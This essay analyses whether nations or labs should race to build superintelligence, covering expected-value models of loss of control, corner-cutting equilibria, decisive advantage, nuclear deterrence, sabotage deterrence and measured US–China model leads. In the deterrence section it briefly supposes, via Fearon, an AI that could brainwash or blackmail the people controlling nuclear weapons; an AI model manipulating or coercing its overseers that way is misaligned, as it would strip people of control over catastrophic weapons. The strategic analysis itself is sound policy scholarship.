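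Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, reached a similar conclusion about speed in general. He estimated that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies, with its 10¹³ or so stars, loses about 10²⁹ potential lives if minds can run on computers, and more than 10¹³ if they can't. But like Ord, he thought such losses gave little reason to rush, because cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

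Supporters of racing can accept all of this. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, and they may think a rival's permanent dictatorship would do that. To follow his advice to minimise existential risk, they would then have to weigh one existential risk against another, which again depends on p, q and r.

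The scale stops cancelling if one of the options gives up the cosmos altogether. The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a world where nobody builds superintelligence a value of 0, winning a value of W and doom a negative value D. A country whose rival holds back should also hold back if

$$p > \frac{W}{W + |D|}$$

The post replies to Hunter Ash, who argued on X that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That is true only if winning is at least as good as doom is bad. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

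A commenter on the post objects that it might be, because the winner would get the resources of the whole lightcone. This objection works if holding back means that humanity never leaves Earth. If holding back only delays superintelligence, humanity still has nearly all of the cosmic future ahead of it. Doom would destroy that future, while the winner of a race would gain only the difference between having it all and sharing it. The size of that future therefore increases the loss from doom by at least as much as it increases the gain from winning.

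Another argument for haste doesn't depend on astronomical stakes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist and compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". On that view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, since everyone alive will otherwise die. But this reason to hurry would apply even without a rival, and it gives no weight to the future people who make the lightcone seem so valuable. The same commenter notes that a leader who hopes to live more or less forever has a personal reason to hurry, which citizens may not want their government to act on.

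### If the first developer doesn't take everything

So far the formula assumes that somebody wins outright. Let w be the chance that the first developer really does take all, and s the value of a future that several powers share. The expected value becomes

$$(1-p)\,[\,w(r + q(1-r)) + (1-w)s\,]$$

If p and q stay the same, r is 0 and s is 0.75, racing is worth 0.6 + 0.04w and holding back is worth 0.675 − 0.225w. Racing is then better only if w is above about 0.28. Someone who regards a rival's victory as worthless should still hold back if they think the chance of an outright victory is below that threshold.

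The value of s depends partly on whether twice as many resources are twice as good. If they are, half the reachable universe is worth half as much as all of it. But Bostrom observed in 2003 that Bill Gates didn't seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. Suppose that, starting from one galaxy, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. Then half of 20 billion galaxies is worth about 97% as much as all of them, and each side would lose almost nothing by dividing them peacefully. In the example, raising s from 0.5 to 0.97 raises the threshold for w from about 0.21 to 0.34. Bostrom warned, however, that future technology might provide new ways to turn resources into well-being, in which case returns might not fall so quickly.

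People who change w should usually change p as well because, as Katzke and Futerman argue, the conditions that would make a lead decisive also make loss of control more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* complains that many people dismiss alignment on the grounds that AI is just another technology, yet insist that winning is crucial. In the original example, with r at 0, racing would no longer be worthwhile if it pushed p above about 0.44.

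### How enmity makes a race more dangerous

In the formula, one side accepts extra danger in exchange for a better chance of winning. When several sides race, the danger depends on what each expects the others to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, which later researchers have extended.

Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level z, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's z and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

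A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. So e equals 1 − r in the formula above.

In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Suppose every team has chosen safety level z, and one considers lowering its level by a tiny amount ε.

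- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth ez more to it than letting another team win, so it gains εez/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now a little more dangerous, so it loses ε/n.

No team wants to change its level when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

$$z = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at z = 1 if that fraction is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone. With µ at 1, it gives these results:

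| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

With two teams and enmity at 1, each team has an expected value of only 0.25. If both had chosen total safety, each would still have won half the time, for an expected value of 0.5. Because both teams cut corners, their gains cancel out, but the danger remains.

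A low r therefore makes victory valuable, and when both sides hold that view of each other, it also raises p. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and write that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states, similarly finds that a moderately adversarial laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

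More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception in the 2013 model is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though only a handful of companies can afford to compete at the frontier.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs. In Gan's main example, three racing labs go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three are under the same limit on the share of computing power they spend on making AI more capable, the transition takes 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the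 AI Futures Project, and how far the risk falls depends on how quickly Gan assumes safety research progresses.

### Whether rivals should know how far ahead they are

Surprisingly, in the 2013 model, knowing more about the teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, enmity at 1 and µ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if both know both. Teams that know they are nearly tied have the most to gain from skimping on safety. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own, but it is always safest for them to know neither.

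Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change this conclusion by adding luck. A lower-scoring state can win in their model, whereas the highest score always wins in the 2013 model. A "decisiveness" parameter sets how reliably a better score brings victory, unlike w, which concerns how much the winner gets. They find that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In their main numerical example, private information becomes safer once decisiveness is high enough that a lead of 0.1 in score wins about 65% of the time. With enough luck, a small lead is less worth chasing, and states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

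They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own, and in 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its 40. The case shows that a mistaken belief can drive a race, but it is weaker evidence about safety, since it mainly led the United States to build more missiles rather than to build them less carefully.

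Openness may also help rivals restrain each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. When the risk of disaster is low, both race. At intermediate risk they may race or pace themselves, and at high risk racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. If firms can hide their latest systems, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

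All these models assume players who calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. Their choices depended not only on their attitude to risk but also on early momentum, what the opponent did and fear of falling behind. But each player's unsafe choices put only that player at risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when one side's gamble endangers both.

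### Whether a tiny chance of cosmic control should count

Multiplying by astronomical numbers can produce conclusions that almost nobody accepts. If the future could hold 10⁵⁸ digital minds, as Bostrom estimates, then a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of securing that future is worth 10¹⁸ lives in expectation, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive. Someone who only maximises expected value should prefer that chance to saving everyone on Earth. Philosophers call this "fanaticism". In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can promise a larger reward to make up for your doubt.

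Bostrom's 2003 essay is open to the Pascal's mugging objection because he writes that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of eventual colonisation outweighs any effect on its timing. One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But if 1,000 companies each create and ignore a one-in-a-million risk, the combined risk is about one in a thousand. Another response is to cap how good an outcome can be, which avoids the objection but also removes most of the extra weight that colonising galaxies was supposed to add.

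None of this may matter, because the chance of cosmic control may not be that small. If each of the first three premises of the argument for racing had a 10% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a one in a thousand chance that all three were true. Governments act on smaller risks. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of severe core damage below about one in 10,000 per reactor per year.

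A one-in-a-thousand chance that the stakes are cosmic still doesn't favour racing, because cosmic stakes multiply the harm of losing control as well as the benefit of winning. The objection is stronger against someone who admits that racing is dangerous on Earth but says that a one-in-a-billion improvement in the odds of a good cosmic future outweighs the danger. Nobody can estimate the effects of racing that precisely. Racing could just as easily worsen the odds by one in a billion, and multiplying the effect by 10⁵⁸ doesn't show whether it is good or bad. Policy should rest on effects large enough for people to have some evidence of their direction.

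### What people disagree about in each variable

| Variable | Factual question | Moral question |
|---|---|---|
| p: loss of control | How hard is superintelligence to control, and how much danger does haste add? | Would a future run by AI be worthless? |
| q: our side wins | Does the rival speed up when we do? | Who counts as "our side"? |
| r: a rival's future | What would the rival do with lasting power? | How much worse would that be than what we would do? |
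| w: winner takes all | Can a lead become decisive and permanent? | None |
| s: a shared future | Would several powers keep the peace? | Is part of the universe nearly as good as all of it? |

Tegmark opposes racing mainly because he thinks p is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI implies a low w. Aschenbrenner thinks w is high and r is low. Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away makes sense only if w is close to 1 and r is close to 0.

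Surveys offer some evidence on p. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. This shows that the worry is common among experts, but the surveys don't measure how much racing changes the risk, which the formula requires. If researchers found a way to control superintelligence however fast it was developed, racing would no longer raise p. Anyone with r below 1 and w above 0 would then have a reason to race, provided racing still raised q, and only its ordinary drawbacks would count against it.

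## How large a lead would have to be to become decisive

A company can be six months ahead of its rivals without being close to controlling the world. Its lead becomes decisive only if, before they catch up, it uses the lead to gain an advantage they can't undo. It might use its AI to improve AI so quickly that rivals keep falling further behind, grow until their economies hardly matter, or find a way to disarm them.

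### How months of lead turn into years

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make research run ten times as fast. Over the next six months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. Its rival then reaches the same point and speeds up too, but it is now five years behind by the old measure. If research keeps accelerating, the gap keeps growing. If research slows because chips run short or good ideas get harder to find, the rival can catch up.

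This calculation assumes that the rival must wait six months for its own speed-up. If it steals the leader's model and speeds up at the same time as the leader, its lag shrinks to about 18 days and it is no further behind in ability than before.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), cites an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. Better software currently has about the same effect as doubling a developer's computing power every six months. At the faster rate, each doubling would take one to two months. By the time a rival six months behind reached the point where the leader sped up, the leader's better software would be equivalent to having 8 to 64 times the rival's computing power, instead of twice as much.

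A big lead in AI may not be enough to win a war. Aschenbrenner puts the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991 at 20 to 30 years. Gaining 25 years of progress in six months would require research to run 50 times as fast as normal. If it ran three to six times as fast, the leader would need a head start of four to eight years. The comparison is crude, because faster software research doesn't speed up factories and weapons tests by the same amount. But one invention sometimes matters more than decades of general progress.

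Katzke and Futerman assume that a decisive lead requires a sudden jump in ability. Kokotajlo had already disputed that idea in 2019. According to Sytsma's summary, he argued that decisive advantages could emerge even if progress is gradual and continuous. This is possible because gradual progress can still be very fast. An air force with the planes of 1935 would have had little chance against one with the planes of 1945, although aircraft improved steadily in between. If AI made that much progress possible in one year, a country a year behind would be in the position of the older air force.

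The main objection to Kokotajlo is that the leader would struggle to keep its work secret for that long. Developers fund research by selling products, and those products reveal how they work. According to Forethought, OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, was enough on its own to make similar systems much easier to reproduce. A developer could keep its best models for internal use, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next ones. Gradual progress also gives rivals time to notice and to pool their efforts, steal the work or attack.

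For this route to work, the leader has to speed up well before anyone else, keep its methods secret while it does so, and turn the extra research into usable power before progress levels off.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Tom Davidson of Forethought asks whether a country could win through economic growth alone. Today a country can build machines much faster than it can raise workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to build more of them, which would give it more output to reinvest. Davidson thinks growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger, though he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

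In a toy version of this argument, output y grows at a rate equal to its own square:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y^2 \quad\text{so that}\quad y(t) = \frac{y_0}{1 - y_0 t}$$

Here y₀ is output at the start, and the units of time are arbitrary. If the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1, their outputs develop like this:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Ratio with partial copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
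| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 8.1 |

If both economies grew exponentially at the same rate, the leader would stay twice the follower's size. In the toy case, the follower always reaches each level of output 0.5 units of time after the leader, yet the leader goes from twice its size to 51 times. The formula gives the leader infinite output at time 0.5, so any real economy would have to stop following it before then. Davidson thinks that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of it, and that with the best possible technology it could double in weeks.

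The last column shows what happens if the follower copies some of the leader's technology, so that it grows at a rate halfway between its original rate and the leader's. The final ratio is then about 8 instead of 51. If the follower copied everything and grew as fast as the leader, the ratio would stay at 2.

Trade weakens the result too, because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others. Davidson thinks the United States could pass that threshold, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give America about 70%. (The figure makes sense if the eightfold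 rise applies to the ratio of America's output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to about 8:3. Multiplying America's share by eight would give more than total world output.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to work out how to make the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level for a while. A country that expected its economy to double every year might accept that, or it could withdraw from trade gradually and only slow its growth.

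He takes copying more seriously. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might tell workers in Germany how to turn a car plant into a robot factory. The robots made there would then build more robots, and German firms could take them apart to see how they work. Washington could ban such sales, but American companies would lose a lot of money and Chinese competitors might take their customers.

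Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way is for America and its allies to extend their current controls on AI chips. The winner would then be a group of governments that had to keep agreeing with one another, rather than a single country or company. Its members might also worry about the precedent, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25.

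A single company would find it harder still. Davidson supposes it has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of robots and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would overtake everyone else in nine months. If it doubled every year, which is closer to Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, overtaking them would take nearly nine years, and the company would have to keep its monopoly and fend off its own government throughout.

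### When feedback outruns copying

Sytsma studies when an early lead grows and when it fades. He calls a lead that reinforces itself until followers can't catch up a "decisive economic advantage". In his model, two blocs differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Copying and competition shrink these gaps. But developers also learn from wider use how to improve their AI, better AI encourages wider use, and the income pays for more hardware.

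A lead can therefore grow even if AI doesn't speed up its own development. While hardware is plentiful, this happens when

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

where β is how much wider use improves the AI, ρ is how much better AI widens its use, and the two λs measure how quickly the gaps in quality and in use would otherwise close. In one of Sytsma's examples β and ρ are both 0.9 and both gaps close at a rate of 0.2, so the comparison is 0.81 against 0.04 and the lead grows. In another, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and the gaps close at 0.25. Then it is 0.005 against about 0.06, and the lead disappears.

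Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, drawing most of the other numbers at random from wide ranges. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the simulations, regardless of the head start. A longer head start mostly made the bad outcomes worse. When investment responded quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of simulations with a 3-month head start and 62% of those with a 24-month head start.

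These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not odds. In five-eighths of the range for one crucial number, a lead in AI quality reinforces itself, as it would in an intelligence explosion. Of the roughly 2,500 runs with such values, 78% ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with between 5% and 6% of the roughly 1,500 other runs. So the results depend far more on whether a lead reinforces itself than on whether it starts at three months or two years.

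Whether rivals can stop the leader from pulling away also depends heavily on whether progress is self-reinforcing. Sytsma simulated rivals who start restricting the leader's chips, supply chains and expansion once its income is five times theirs. The toughest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12% of cases with it.

The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, that its developers keep control of it, and that copying gets no easier as the gap widens. Sytsma acknowledges that if copying did get easier, the gap would not grow without limit, though it might still become very large.

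Even a hundredfold gap in income wouldn't give the richer side control. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's output, and they haven't been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. For growth to be decisive, the leader would need to have more than half of world output, alone or with loyal allies. It would also have to spend years advancing faster than rivals could copy it, and those rivals would have to be unable to stop it by force.

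### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Before 1945, a country that fell far behind in wealth and weapons could expect to lose a war. To deter an attack, a nuclear-armed country needs only a second-strike capability, meaning it could still destroy some of its attacker's cities after being attacked. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to take this ability away. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win such a conflict if it cares more about the outcome.

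To escape retaliation, the leader would have to destroy all its rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about the problem in Foreign Affairs in 2025, discussed these options on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

AI seems well suited to finding the weapons, which requires picking out faint patterns in huge amounts of data from satellites, sonar and intercepted signals. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker must search for missiles carried on trucks. But the defender can put netting over roads, build decoys and drive the trucks faster, none of which requires advanced AI. Submarines are harder to find than trucks because seawater blocks radar and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. A single submarine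 that escapes could carry as many as 200 warheads.

Cutting communications wouldn't be enough to prevent nuclear retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire back if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch missiles automatically if its leaders were dead. A missile shield would have less than 30 minutes to track hundreds of warheads and decoys travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. Even a perfect shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a port.

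The attacker needs all of this to work the first time and can't rehearse it. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of a country's 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. With a 99.99% chance for each, it has a 99% chance of destroying them all. A superintelligence could conceivably be that good, but a president would have to risk the country's cities on its untested estimate.

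Pimpale (2026), by contrast, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could upset the balance that has limited conflict between the great powers since the late 1950s. A first strike that crippled an enemy's nuclear forces could start and end a war within hours. The case for deterrence is weakest if progress is very fast, because most of the defences Fearon and Winter-Levy describe require the defender to see the danger in time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept this. A rival would notice sensors spreading across the ocean, but it might not notice that the leader had become much better at analysing data it already collected. Fearon also admits that he doesn't know what could be done about an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, though he considers such mind control fanciful.

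Some American strategists don't think a strike has to destroy all of a rival's weapons. They see a real difference between losing two cities and losing 20, so an AI that could find 90% of the weapons might make a leader bolder in a crisis. Most academics reply that the remaining 10% would still be devastating.

Nuclear weapons protect only the nine countries that have them, and their close allies. A leader in AI might dominate many other countries and still be unable to give orders to Russia, China or North Korea on anything they considered vital. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit deterrence with helping to keep the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war, and ask whether AGI will break it. The military route works only if AGI does. The leader must be able to disarm every hostile nuclear power, know that it can, and be willing to try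 before its rivals adapt.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Rivals who fear that the leader will manage this have a reason to stop it early. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes a system of deterrence based on that fear, called "mutual assured AI malfunction" after mutual assured destruction. As IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the argument, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone, so they will stop it with cyberattacks on its data centres or, if necessary, by bombing the data centres and their power supplies. If each side knows the other can do this, neither should expect to gain from rushing to build superintelligence.

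Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation against a country's cities if it attacks, but this proposal threatens its computers before it has harmed anyone. The two sides therefore need to agree on what counts as going too far. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a training run that will produce superintelligence may look much like one that will produce a better chatbot. A rival therefore risks starting a conflict over nothing if it strikes too early and being too late if it waits.

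Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, points out that sabotage can be hard to trace, and a country can't credibly threaten to retaliate for a cyberattack if it doesn't know who was behind it. This makes sabotage more tempting, especially as some forms take few enough resources to be worth trying even when they will probably fail. He also doubts that China would necessarily want to stop an American project, since it might prefer to let the Americans do the expensive work, steal the results and put them to use faster. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests tying any threat of force to defined safety and security standards, so that a government knows in advance which actions would provoke it.

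Other critics reject the fear behind the proposal. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats it as an example of hype about military AI. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser of the race, a government would have no good reason to bomb a data centre, but might do so anyway if its leaders believed the hype. The threat of sabotage works as a deterrent only while governments believe that the first to build superintelligence would take everything, and if it works, that belief is never tested.

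### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The United States once had the kind of lead that advocates of racing hope for. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and it had the world's largest economy. But it didn't gain control of the world. During those four years, communists took power in Czechoslovakia and were winning the civil war in China. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Americans supplied the city by air instead of threatening Moscow with destruction to make him back down.

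One reason is that the lead was smaller than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in the middle of 1948, and it had sent most of its wartime army home. In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. They expected it to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or to keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe. The Soviet Union had lost roughly ten times as many people in the war against Germany and had kept fighting.

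Politics held the Americans back as well. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy says American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and didn't want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. In 1946 they offered to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. The Americans also thought they had more time. As late as July 1949, the CIA considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. That bomb was largely a copy of the American design, which spies had given to Soviet scientists.

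When the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb, roughly four years after the United States did, the United States had well over 100. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes this as parity, but the United States stayed far ahead in numbers into the 1960s. That lead didn't give it control over the Soviet Union, because even a few Soviet bombs that might get through made an attack too dangerous.

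Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that AI strategists can still learn much from Cold War debates about nuclear weapons, provided they are discerning. A lead in superintelligence would differ from the American nuclear monopoly because a superintelligence might help design better bombs, build more of them and govern a conquered country, none of which an atomic bomb could do. It might remove the shortage of weapons that limited the Americans in 1946. It wouldn't by itself remove the political reasons for restraint, but those reasons applied to an elected government that had just finished a world war, and a dictator with the same four-year monopoly might have acted differently.

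## How long leads in AI have lasted

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Leads in modern AI have been much shorter. From 2023 to 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by 4 to 14 months, and in the autumn of 2026 first place among American companies changed hands within weeks. If that pattern continues, others will build superintelligence soon after the first developer does. A lead of a few months could still be decisive if progress became fast enough, so it also matters whether leads are getting longer.

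### Measuring a lead

The usual measure of a lead is the time a follower takes to match a score the leader has already reached. This time is hard to determine precisely because companies release models every few months and a follower rarely gets exactly the leader's old score.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scores 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from that November, scores 153.5. So Kimi K2.6 scored higher than an eight-month-old American model and lower than a five-month-old one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to measure the gap. Counting from the nearest higher-scoring model makes it look too short, and counting from the nearest lower-scoring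 one makes it look too long. scaling01 thinks the best method is to fit a smooth line to each side's scores and compare the lines.

The length of a lead also depends on what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) and looked for the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. To allow for error, Epoch resampled its test results many times and counted the two models as level if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. By that generous standard, open-weight models were four months behind on average. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average would have been six months.

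Epoch also found that the gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

### Why public scores can mislead

Developers can train a model to do well on particular tests. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot's model passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late October 2026 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Within days, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a new version, 60% of which was made up of tests with private questions or held-out answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the new version and Kimi scored 46. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

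The new version also measures somewhat different skills, so not all of that change is evidence of training for the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro still beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one of its tests of office work.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar difference when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, in April 2026. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months. On a public test of fixing software bugs, DeepSeek's model solved 74% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On CAISI's own private test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results.

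Private tests only help with models that outsiders can use. Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A company may also have a better model that it hasn't shown anyone. Because the leading American companies have often held models back, published scores probably understate their lead over open-weight rivals.

Scores that ignore cost can make a lead look smaller or larger than it is. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same score, but Argon produced 62,000 tokens (fragments of words) per task and Astra produced 27,000. A follower can therefore gain part of its score by letting its model work for longer. But a weaker model may also be so cheap that people use it far more. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis put the cost of a task at $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.04 with OpenAI's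 GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The gap between China and the United States

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to December 2025, American companies built every model at the frontier of its index, and Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

CAISI's newer estimates use a method from exam design. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

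$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

It then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. This lets CAISI place models from different years on one scale, where an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

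Two months later, the gap looked a little smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds the Chinese model, released in June 2026, about equal overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. In cyber ability, it was close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The lag was therefore six months overall and four months in cyber ability. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two newer and stronger models.

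But hacking results vary a lot from model to model. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in British and American government tests in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. K3's successor did much better. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the October model did about as well on three simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June.

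Stanford University's AI Index seems to contradict this. Its April 2026 report, as quoted by Business Today (2026), says that the gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed" and that their models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. One of those changes came soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. By March 2026, the best American model was ahead by 2.7%.

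Stanford's 2.7% figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings, and the 2.7% was a difference of 39 points, which means people prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. The percentage means very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, 2.7% would become 1.6% without any change in the models. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those are in a different unit.

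People also vote for the answers they like, which may not be the ones that solve hard problems. Stanford's figure therefore suggests that ordinary users would notice little difference between the best American and Chinese models, but it is poor evidence about which country is closer to automating AI research.

| Comparison | Measured by | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models | Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
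| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and American models | CAISI | June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| Best open-weight and closed models | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter standard |
| The same, in cyber only | AISI | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
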